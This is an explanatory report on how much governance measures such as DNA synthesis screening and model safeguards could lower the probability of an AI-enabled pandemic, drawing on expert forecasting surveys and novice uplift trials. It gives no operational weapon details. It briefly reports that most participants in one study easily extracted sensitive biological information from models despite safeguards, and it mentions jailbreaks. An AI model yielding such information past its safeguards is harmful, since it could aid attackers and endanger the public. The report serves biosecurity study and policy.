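# How much governance can reduce the probability of an AI-enabled pandemic, and what the reduction is worth

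## What it means to reduce the probability of an AI-enabled pandemic

An AI-enabled pandemic is a large, human-caused outbreak of disease that would have been less likely without help from artificial intelligence. No confirmed case exists. The concern is that AI systems able to explain laboratory work, or to design biological molecules, will make it easier for someone to start an epidemic. In 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because, after their own testing, they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts. Governments also have measures in place, some of them older than modern AI. The value of all these measures depends on how much they lower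 the probability of such an outbreak and on how bad the outbreak would be, and both are hard to estimate.

### Which outbreaks count

In the definition, "less likely" compares the world as it is with one in which AI gives attackers no help. Suppose that a human-caused epidemic has a 0.6% chance of happening in a given year, and that the chance would be 0.2% without AI's help. The baseline risk is then 0.2%, and the added risk from AI is 0.4 percentage points. If an epidemic broke out, investigators might never learn whether AI had made the difference. On these numbers, they could say only that two in three such epidemics would not have happened without it. Some measures reduce both the baseline risk and the added risk. Screening orders of synthetic DNA, for example, can stop attackers whether they learned their methods at university or from a chatbot, so good enough screening could in principle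 push the total risk below the 0.2% baseline.

The definition excludes natural outbreaks, although they kill more people on average. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues used computer simulations of future epidemics to estimate that respiratory pandemics will kill 2.5 million people a year worldwide. This is a long-run average over many years with few deaths and a few years with very many.

Laboratory accidents are harder to separate from AI-enabled pandemics. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses "biosecurity" for preventing the deliberate or unauthorised creation and release of harmful agents, and "biosafety" for preventing accidents in legitimate research. An ordinary laboratory leak is a biosafety failure that doesn't involve AI, but a pandemic caused by the accidental escape of a pathogen designed with AI would fit the definition.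 Forecasts of "human-caused" epidemics therefore need careful reading, because the phrase can cover both accidents and attacks. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2023) avoids this problem by giving separate estimates for natural, accidental and deliberate pandemics.

Attacks with agents that do not spread from person to person are also a separate matter. They can kill only the people the attacker exposes, whereas a contagious agent goes on spreading after the attacker has stopped. The attacks on record have been small. *Biosecurity 2026*, a bibliography for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (Graham, Keay and colleagues, 2026), summarises one count of 33 bioterrorist attacks from 1970 to 2019, which together caused 9 deaths and 806 injuries. Because that record contains no deliberate pandemic, nobody can calculate the yearly probability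 of one from it, and every estimate is a judgement, some better informed than others.

### How large is "large"?

Studies set very different death thresholds for the events they consider. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, counts an event as an epidemic if a transmissible pathogen causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. It covers only attacks by one to five people who take no direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, asked about a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths. The same institute's 2022 forecasting tournament defined a "catastrophe" as the death of at least 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million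 people, within five years. The 2009 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 284,000 people, which is above the two lower thresholds, but the tournament's threshold is nearly 3,000 times higher than that toll.

The tournament shows how much the choice matters. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports the answers of two groups: superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong measured record in forecasting contests, and a small set of specialists in biological risk. For an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity, the median superforecaster gave a probability of 4%. For one that kills 10%, the figure was 0.8%. Among the specialists it went from 10.25% to 3%. (The questions belonged to different parts of the exercise and not everyone answered both, so the threshold may not explain the whole drop.)

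These forecasts also run to 2100, while Righetti and the later survey give yearly figures. Spread over 78 years, the superforecasters' 4% comes to about 0.05% a year. That is about six times lower than a yearly estimate of 0.3%, and it is for an event hundreds of times larger. Comparing the 4% directly with the 0.3% would make the superforecasters seem far more worried than the people who gave the yearly estimate.

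Even within one group, answers to related questions can be hard to reconcile. The median specialist expected no biological weapons attack to kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, but gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity. The questions use different dates, which accounts for some of the gap. Williams suggests that forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes to disaster, or may have been thinking of routes the questions didn't cover.

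### Two routes from AI to a pandemic

AI could let more people do what experts can already do, or let experts do what nobody can do yet. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, linked these routes to two kinds of system. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, make existing knowledge easier to find and apply. Biological design tools, specialised models that predict or design proteins, genomes and other biological molecules, extend what a skilled team can make. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) calls the two effects "diffusion" and "amplification".

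Diffusion raises the probability of a pandemic by increasing the number of people able to start one. Very few people would want to start an epidemic, and most of those few could not do it. If AI made ten times as many people capable, and the same share of them tried, there would be ten times as many attempts by people able to succeed. Sandbrink points out that the share could also rise, since AI could make the work look more achievable and so tempt more people to try. On the other hand, much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and find it hard to put into words, and a chatbot may not teach it well. Diffusion depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they had before, such as the internet. A model that only repeats what any search engine would have found provides no uplift, even if its answers are alarming.

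Uplift also depends on who uses the AI. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain mostly information and help with problems, and to remain limited by their own skills. Organised groups can do more with the same information because they can pool expertise and equipment. States gain relatively less because they start from a high level, but a modest improvement may matter more for them because they already have specialists and laboratories.

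Amplification is the more speculative route. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has yet shown AI designing a novel human pathogen that researchers then built and tested, though they think the gap between design and physical result is narrowing. Sandbrink worries that better design would produce agents worse than anything in nature, and might make biological weapons more attractive to states, which have tended to find them unpredictable. In a 2025 article that Graham and colleagues summarise, Cross and Carus accept that AI can lower some barriers for states but say the biggest bottlenecks are real-world testing and delivery.

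The distinction between diffusion and amplification affects both the risk estimate and the choice of measures. Diffusion mainly raises the probability of an event. Amplification may also raise the probability, but it mainly raises the number of deaths if the event happens. Righetti deals mostly with diffusion, so he says his result might be better read as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI. Making a chatbot refuse a novice's questions does little to reduce the risk from a state laboratory with its own design tools. The two routes may also merge, since a language model could serve as a plain-language interface to a design tool and enable more people to cause the greater harm. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate over whether AI mostly helps experts or novices.

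### What a reduction is worth

The basic formula is short:

*value of a measure = (yearly probability without it − yearly probability with it) × harm if the event happens − yearly cost*

The residual risk is the probability that remains with the measure in force. Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the average number of deaths if it happens. Harm can be measured in deaths or money, but harm and cost must be in the same unit to subtract one from the other, which means putting a price on a life saved.

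Suppose a measure costs $1 billion a year and halves the probability of an event that would kill a million people. If the yearly probability starts at 1%, the measure lowers it to 0.5%. The relative reduction, measured as a share of the starting probability, is 50%, and the absolute reduction is 0.5 percentage points. Expected deaths fall from 10,000 a year to 5,000, at a cost of $200,000 per death avoided. If the probability starts at 0.01% instead, the relative reduction is still 50%, but the absolute reduction is only 0.005 percentage points, and the same $1 billion avoids 50 expected deaths at $20 million each. Knowing that a measure halves the risk is therefore not enough to decide whether to pay for it. The decision also depends on the starting probability, which nobody can observe.

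Real estimates work the same way but are much less certain. Righetti considers a future in which AI systems coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack, with no new safeguards. In his central estimate, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. He estimates that this increase amounts to 12,000 expected deaths a year, or a loss of about $100 billion. A measure that undid the whole increase would be worth that much a year, less its cost. But his 90% range for the probability with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the low end equals his central estimate without AI.

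In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert thought that a package of safeguards would cut the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. This 0.85-point reduction is the same size as Righetti's increase, but Righetti's $100 billion figure doesn't apply to it. The survey's event has a threshold ten times higher and is not limited to lone attackers, so the average harm per percentage point is different.

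For measures that make an outbreak less deadly without changing its probability, the value is the probability multiplied by the reduction in harm, minus the cost. At a yearly probability of 1%, a defence that cut deaths from a million to 600,000 would prevent an expected 4,000 deaths a year. If another measure had already halved the probability, the same defence would prevent only 2,000. Adding the separate benefits of prevention and defence therefore overstates what they achieve together. Most defences also work against natural outbreaks, and a calculation that counts only AI-enabled ones omits that benefit.

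### The measures and the dispute

Four kinds of measure come up repeatedly. Synthesis screening means that makers of synthetic DNA and RNA check both the order and the customer. Model safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and access rules that keep an AI model from helping with biological weapons. Users can remove many of these safeguards from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Research oversight covers the rules governments and funders use to decide which hazardous experiments may go ahead, and under what precautions. Outbreak detection and protection includes disease surveillance, cleaner indoor air, vaccines and antiviral drugs, which aim to limit deaths once an outbreak has begun.

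People who have studied these measures disagree about how much they can do. Some hold that safeguards can remove most of the risk that AI adds. They can cite the survey in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, where the experts' forecast came "close to baseline" with model safeguards and mandatory synthesis screening. Others think AI has added little risk so far, so safeguards have little to remove. Peppin and colleagues took roughly this view in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) and called the existing studies "nascent, often speculative", though they were judging models that are now about two years old. Still others expect some attackers to get around prevention by turning to another supplier or another model, and would put more effort into defences that work whatever the source of an outbreak. Even people who agreed on the size of a reduction could disagree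 about its worth, because the harm in the formula is also disputed. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.01% chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100, and the median specialist, in a group of only seven, gave 1%. Someone who accepts the higher figure and counts the loss of all future generations as part of the harm will value a reduction of half a percentage point far more than someone who counts only the million lives at stake in an average epidemic.

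## The view that safeguards can remove most of the risk AI adds

Supporters of this view argue that someone who wants to cause an epidemic must find a workable plan, obtain materials, get through laboratory work that often fails, and release something that spreads. Failure at any stage ends the attempt, or at least delays it. An unreliable safeguard can therefore still be useful, and several at different stages can achieve much more than one. If one safeguard stopped half of all attempts and a second, unrelated safeguard stopped half of the rest, a quarter would get through.

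### The case for layers

In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, brought together more than 50 people from universities, companies and government. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), the Federation's summary of the discussion, reports that many participants were confident that governments and companies could already reduce the risk, even though they were unsure how soon an attack might come and by what route. They favoured "defense-in-depth", a series of barriers at different points. Developers control what their models will do and who can use them, suppliers such as gene synthesis companies check what they sell, and health authorities detect outbreaks and respond to them.

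Participants described safeguards on models as "necessary but insufficient", because a malicious user can switch to a different tool. Several of them thought barriers outside the model, such as synthesis screening, were more promising in the near term. Screening makes misuse more expensive and more likely to be discovered, and can give suppliers a clear way to report suspicious customers.

Model safeguards and synthesis screening also fail for different reasons, which is why supporters want both. A supplier can refuse to sell the physical material to someone who got dangerous advice from a chatbot, and a well-guarded model will not give someone who already has the material the skill needed to use it. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls these measures "two critical choke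 points" but warns that both face tough challenges.

The argument that safeguards can remove most of the risk *AI adds*, rather than only reduce risk in general, also depends on who the additional attackers are. By definition, they are people who could not have carried out an attack without AI. A trained virologist whose experiment fails can work out what went wrong or ask a colleague, but a novice may depend entirely on the chatbot. Seth Donoughe, a scientist at the pandemic prevention nonprofit SecureBio, told TIME in July 2025 that because of AI the necessary expertise "could become accessible to many, many more people". If those people depend on the model, a model that refuses to help them restores the obstacle they faced before. They are also likely to be the attackers least able to improvise when a supplier turns down an order.

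This reasoning fits diffusion much better than amplification, since a skilled team has more ways to recover from a setback. For specialised biological tools, some of the barriers have yet to be invented. O'Prey and Teran, in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, draw on an exercise that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, ran with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Senior leaders responded to a fictional pandemic, engineered by an extremist group using AI, that killed 60 million people. O'Prey and Teran conclude that existing security regimes are not equipped for such a threat but that "multiple intervention opportunities exist" to reduce the risk. Their first recommendation is to fund research to establish effective guardrails for AI tools in biology. This supports more optimism about the potential of safeguards than about their current effect.

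Neither the exercise nor the roundtable can show how large the reduction would be. An invented scenario can help officials find places to intervene, but it can't show how often those interventions would succeed. The roundtable's findings are mostly the views of "several" attendees, with no count of how many agreed, and its policy options do not carry the participants' endorsement. Participants also complained that testing lags well behind the technology. One observed that the research shaping policy in 2025 dated from 2024 and used models created in 2022. Researchers can't measure what share of uplift a safeguard removes unless they can measure uplift with confidence.

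A layer of protection can also exist but work badly. The United States set up BioWatch to detect releases of biological agents in cities, but naturally occurring microbes often triggered false alarms, which undermined trust in the system and complicated rapid response. The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to how much protection they give. People who think safeguards can remove most of the risk AI adds can, however, cite one set of numbers, probability estimates from experts.

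### What the 2025 survey found

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters in what it called the largest study yet of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. It published the results in July 2025. The experts included faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers from think tanks that work on biosecurity. Twenty-seven reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity alone and 8 in laboratory biology alone. Most had a doctorate. The institute invited the superforecasters because of their strong results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

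Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They gave one forecast without any particular assumption about AI, then forecasts for 13 scenarios in which language models had reached a specified level of ability. For some scenarios, they also estimated how safeguards would change the risk. The experts' main answers were as follows.

| What the experts assumed | Median probability for 2028 |
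|---|---|
| Nothing in particular about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make living influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same influenza scenario, with both kinds of safeguard in force | 0.4% |

The median rises only about fourfold in the influenza scenario, even though the number of people able to make the virus would grow by far more if half of all non-experts could do it. The experts evidently expected other factors to keep the risk down, presumably including the rarity of people who want to start an epidemic. Their answers fit the idea that AI removes only some of the obstacles to an attack.

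The safeguards in the last row are demanding. The most capable models would have to be proprietary, with closed weights, meaning the developer keeps the model's parameters to itself. Developers would also have to protect those models against jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its restrictions. Major economies would legally require makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders for anything suspicious. The closed-weights condition is easy to miss because the institute's list of key findings includes only jailbreak protection and mandatory screening. The condition appears further down, in the description of the scenario.

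With both measures in force, the median falls by 0.85 percentage points, or 68%. An event expected about once in 80 years becomes one expected about once in 250. AI raises the median by 0.95 points, from 0.3% to 1.25%, so the safeguards remove about 89% of the risk it adds. The institute also tried a milder scenario in which AI enabled 10% of non-experts to make the virus, and the safeguards again brought the risk close to the baseline. Its researchers concluded that the measures come "close to negating" the increase from AI.

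The 89% figure treats the whole reduction as a cut in the risk that AI adds, but screening also works against attackers who never used AI. If the safeguards lowered the risk from those other attackers from 0.3% to 0.2%, the other 0.2 points of the remaining risk would come from AI, and the cut in added risk would be 79%. The total benefit would be the same, but less of it would come from undoing AI's effect. The survey's 0.3% also includes whatever help from AI the experts already thought likely, because it was their forecast for 2028 before they had to assume any particular capability. It is therefore not quite the risk in a world where AI adds nothing.

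The 0.4% figure also applies to the two measures together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. If model safeguards and screening were equally effective and failed independently, each would have to prevent about 43% of the epidemics that would otherwise happen to reach it. If they worked only against the risk AI adds, each would have to prevent about two thirds of that risk. These targets are ambitious for real institutions but well short of perfection, so an expert could doubt that any single safeguard is reliable and still arrive at a figure like 0.4%.

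Superforecasters and experts gave similar estimates of how AI capabilities would affect the risk, and both groups thought safeguards could reduce it substantially. This agreement is mildly reassuring because the two groups disagreed about biological risk in the 2022 tournament that Williams described.

A common way of reporting the survey makes the safeguards look better tested than they are. TIME's article compared the 1.5% directly with the 0.4%, which would imply a reduction of 73%. But the institute asked about safeguards in the influenza scenarios, and the 1.5% belongs to the scenario with the virology test. Starting from 1.25% instead of 1.5% changes the calculated reduction only slightly. The mismatch matters more because the virology test is the milestone AI has passed. Using the 0.4% to judge today's risk means assuming that safeguards would work about as well against a model that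 gives expert advice as in a world where half of non-experts can already make a virus. They might well work better against such a model, because people would have further to go without its help, but that is a guess.

### How much weight the forecast can bear

All of these numbers are opinions, and the outcome will do little to test them. Nearly everyone expects 2028 to pass without such an epidemic. Even ten years without one would have a probability of about 88% at a yearly risk of 1.25%, and 96% at 0.4%, so such a decade would hardly distinguish a world with excellent safeguards from one with none. The best available check is how well the same people forecast questions that have since been resolved.

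The forecasters underestimated the pace of AI. The median respondent expected language models to match the top team of virologists only after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already did. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8% on the full test, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The institute thought AI had probably also reached another of the listed capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. In a later survey by the institute, however, most respondents overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory.

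The respondents' mistake about timing doesn't make their forecast of the consequences wrong. But it does suggest that many of them had not followed AI closely, and half of the safeguard package depends on AI security. The institute chose its experts for their knowledge of biology and biosecurity, so their views on what screening can catch deserve more weight than their views on whether protection against jailbreaks will hold.

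Most respondents gave their 0.3% estimate while mistakenly expecting that AI would not reach these capabilities by 2028. By their own reasoning, the figure for a world without new safeguards should now be nearer 1.5%. The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again to see whether they had raised their estimates as they said they would. This would be a useful test, because people often find it easier to say that news would change their minds than to change them.

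*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports on the institute's later survey, which asked 77 people a slightly different question. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. With a spread that wide, the median is little evidence that the middle respondent is right.

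A change in the median can also mislead. For example, one expert might expect safeguards to lower the risk from 0.5% to 0.4%, a second from 1.25% to 1.2%, and a third from 5% to 0.3%. The median would fall from 1.25% to 0.4%, exactly as in the survey, although two of the three expect safeguards to do very little. Real answers are unlikely to be this extreme, but the two medians can't rule it out, so they don't show that the typical expert thinks safeguards would remove 68% of the risk.

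Asking people to forecast the risk in a world with screening laws also doesn't isolate the effect of those laws. A respondent told to imagine that every major economy requires screening may picture governments that cooperate well and take biological threats seriously, and may lower the forecast partly for that reason. Another may suspect that something frightening made those governments act, and raise the forecast. Both forecasts mix the effect of the safeguards with the kind of world that would adopt them. A government deciding whether to pass a screening law needs an estimate of the law's effect alone.

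A second, independent estimate would help, but Righetti's model of lone attackers, published the same year, doesn't quite qualify. The Forecasting Research Institute lists Righetti as an author of the survey, and in his report he thanks Williams and the institute for helping to run a forecasting survey. The two projects use different methods, so agreement between them is some evidence, but weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected researchers would be.

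The institute's answer to some of this is that the direction of the survey's results matters more than the exact figures. Josh Rosenberg, its chief executive, told TIME that AI capabilities expected in the near term "could meaningfully increase the risk" but that "there are good policy responses to it". The survey is fairly persuasive on direction. Specialists and generalists both expected the risk to rise with AI's abilities and to fall substantially with safeguards, and the argument from multiple barriers explains why it should. But the claim that safeguards can remove *most* of the added risk is about size, so it depends on the figures.

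They also describe a package that governments and developers have not put in place. If there is a one in four chance that all of it is in force in 2028, and otherwise none of it is, the expected risk in the influenza scenario is about 1.04%. That is a reduction of 0.21 percentage points, a quarter of the survey's 0.85. A partial package would also reduce the risk, by an amount that depends on which part is missing. At the time of the survey, companies that made synthetic DNA had no legal duty to screen the sequences customers ordered, according to TIME. Keeping the weights of proprietary models closed does not restrict open models, which people can already use and adapt in private, "outside any regulatory regime", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put it. If open models become good enough to give attackers the same help, protecting the proprietary ones will reduce the risk much less,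 and most of the protection will have to come from screening. On the earlier assumption that each half of the package prevents 43% of epidemics, screening alone would leave a yearly risk of about 0.7%, more than twice the baseline.

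## The view that AI has added little risk so far

The experts in the 2025 survey forecast a 1.25% risk on the assumption that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. Sceptics doubt that AI has done anything like this. If AI has so far added 0.05 percentage points to the annual risk rather than 0.95, perfect safeguards on AI models would remove only 0.05 points, and the same money might save more lives elsewhere. Screening synthetic DNA would keep more of its value because it also works against attackers who don't use AI.

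### Skill, money and failed attacks

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on how people assess biological risk from AI, likens laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery. People learn it from a mentor and by failing many times, then teach it to others. AI has made instructions easier to find, but having them doesn't mean someone can follow them successfully.

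In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, argued that this problem has held back governments too. She argued that the know-how belongs to teams as well as individuals, and that poor management or heavy secrecy can destroy it, so money and equipment don't guarantee a working weapon. The Soviet Union built a large arsenal, but it had decades and tens of thousands of staff. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon in 1995, had plenty of money and some scientifically trained members, but its earlier attempts at biological attacks caused no known deaths.

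The wider record of biological terrorism also supports this view. No terrorist has caused an epidemic. Of the 806 injuries in the 33 attacks from 1970 to 2019, 751 came from one incident in 1984, when members of a commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant food. All of the victims survived. Anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001 killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, so the attack that required the most skill apparently came from someone who already had it.

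This record is only weak evidence about small yearly probabilities, though. If the risk were 0.3% a year, the chance of no deliberate epidemic in 50 years would be 86%. At 1.5% a year it would still be 47%. Fifty quiet years are strong evidence only against yearly risks above about 6%, far higher than any of the baseline estimates. Almost all of those years also came before AI could give useful laboratory advice. The failures are more informative about why attacks fail. If past attackers lacked knowledge, AI might have helped them, but if they lacked practical laboratory skill and a competent organisation, it might have made little difference.

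The philosopher David Thorstad raises a related doubt in his essay series *Exaggerating the Risks*, arguing that people who put a high probability on biological catastrophe have offered little detailed evidence for it. He mainly disputes the claim that an engineered pathogen could end humanity, a far larger catastrophe than an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. A reader could accept his argument and still think that smaller AI-enabled pandemics are worth preventing.

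### The early studies

When *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* appeared in late 2024, the research on chatbots and biological weapons consisted mainly of planning exercises. In one from 2023, small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that language models would make pandemic agents "widely accessible". The study had no comparison group using an ordinary search engine, so it could not measure how much the chatbots helped.

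Later studies did make that comparison. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, gave some of 45 participants a language model as well as the internet, and their plans did not score significantly higher than the others'. OpenAI ran a similar study with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates, and found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model but published neither the sample size nor the full method. Peppin and colleagues also noticed that the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in all three studies.

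They were right that this was a poor basis for alarm, but it was a poor basis for reassurance too, since a study of 45 people can easily miss a real effect and none of these exercises tested whether anyone could carry out a plan. They argued more broadly that planning is only an early stage, after which an attacker still needs skills, equipment and materials, and they cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. But if AI gave the same ability to one person in 100,000, that number would more than triple.

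### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial that Active Site, a nonprofit, ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, they used low-risk materials to attempt tasks that resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 people chosen at random had the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the scientists who judged their results did not know who had used AI.

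The researchers' main measure, chosen in advance, was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI and five people without it completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the rates for each task.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% |
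| Production of a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| All three | 5% | 7% |

There were only nine successes in total, so one or two more by chance could have reversed the order of the groups in the last row. The 95% interval for the ratio of their success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

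The researchers also combined all five tasks (the three core ones, a warm-up and an extension) in a statistical model. Its best estimate was that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing the main result, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. But other results also suggest that AI helps. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the group with AI did better on 21 of them. (Active Site's summary counts the steps differently and gives 16 out of 17.) Participants with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

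If AI raised the chance that a lone novice causes an epidemic by the trial's factor of 1.42, it would account for about 30% of the risk from such people, which is the most that perfect safeguards on models could remove. At the top of the trial's interval, the share would be 62%. In the survey's scenario with a 1.25% risk, AI accounted for 76% of the total. The trial therefore supports the sceptics' view that the added risk is small, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't show that AI adds none.

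The trial also produced one result that was unwelcome to them. Cell culture was expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the group without AI succeeded at it. Five people in that group finished all three core tasks without a teacher. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on inexperience to protect the public. They work at SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the virology test that o3 passed, so they aren't neutral about whether such tests matter. But the trial gives their argument some support.

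An attacker's success rates could be higher or lower than these. Participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to arrange all of that, which suggests the rates are too high. Other conditions may have made AI look less useful than it could be. Participants had four hours of training in using it, could not study outside the sessions, and had no specialised software built on top of the models. An attacker might also keep trying for much longer than eight weeks.

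### How forecasters reacted

Before anyone knew the outcome, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, and more than twice that share, 27%, of the AI group. In fact, 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group completed them. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%.

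The virologists mostly erred by greatly overestimating novices' abilities. They were fairly accurate about the effect of AI. Their two medians imply a ratio of 1.33, close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues' statistical model later gave for the three core tasks together. The superforecasters' medians imply a ratio of 2. This comparison is rough, because the ratio of two medians need not match what any individual forecaster believed, but it is a reason not to dismiss the virologists because of one contest.

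Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the results. Their median probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their forecast, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. Some of the changes may have come from seeing one another's forecasts rather than the results. The forecasts also cover laboratory accidents, many of which would not involve novices or chatbots.

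The forecasters also said how a repeat of the trial could change their estimates. If 25% of the AI group succeeded against 5% of the internet group, a fivefold uplift, their median would rise to 0.7%, a little over twice the original 0.3%. One would expect that increase if about a third of the risk depended on how well novices do in a laboratory, and the rest came from accidents, states and people who are already skilled. If half of participants succeeded, the median would be 1.3%, close to the earlier survey's result for a similar assumption.

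They did not expect such results soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. But forecasters have underestimated AI's progress on written tests, and they may be making the same error here.

### Better results on a screen

The results of written tests seem much less favourable to the sceptics. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments, and o3 had already outscored the experts on it. By May 2026 the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

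*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested what novices could do with AI, which a model's own score doesn't show. It used eight sets of computer-based problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The low end of that range is about the same as the top end in the laboratory trial. Four of the sets also allowed a comparison with experts who had no AI, and the novices with AI did better on three of them.

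The comparison with experts somewhat overstates how well the novices did, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The study was also small. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did all the written tests, alternating between working with and without AI, and another 47 did the programming tasks. Still, an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Almost 90% of participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards.

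Both studies gave people o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so a difference in model generation can't explain why only one found a large effect. The difference in results must come from the tasks and how people used the models.

### Why the tests and the trial disagree

The experts who write the questions in a test like SecureBio's have already decided what matters and put it in the right terms. A novice in a laboratory may see something odd and not know that it is worth asking about. Hong and colleagues also point out that novices often can't recognise a wrong answer. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, while o3 alone scored 43.8%, so much of the model's ability was not reflected in the novices' answers.

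Evidence in a real laboratory is also more ambiguous than exam material. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a new set of 100 tasks in November 2026, warns that tests built on images from scientific papers may miss this ambiguity. Some knowledge may also be easier to show than to describe. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture to it.

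Test scores can also overstate a person's ability to complete a long project. Getting 80% of questions right is a good test result, but someone who gets each of five necessary steps right 80% of the time will complete all five only about a third of the time. Laboratory workers can often repeat a failed step, which reduces this effect, but only if they realise which step failed.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that AI's advice was often at fault in the trial, though sceptics tend to blame the result on the novices' lack of manual skill. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA assembly task, which began with some planning at a computer. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only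 12 finished the task, so most seemed to have failed at the bench. But many had requested several options, and the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt. Four more used the wrong method.

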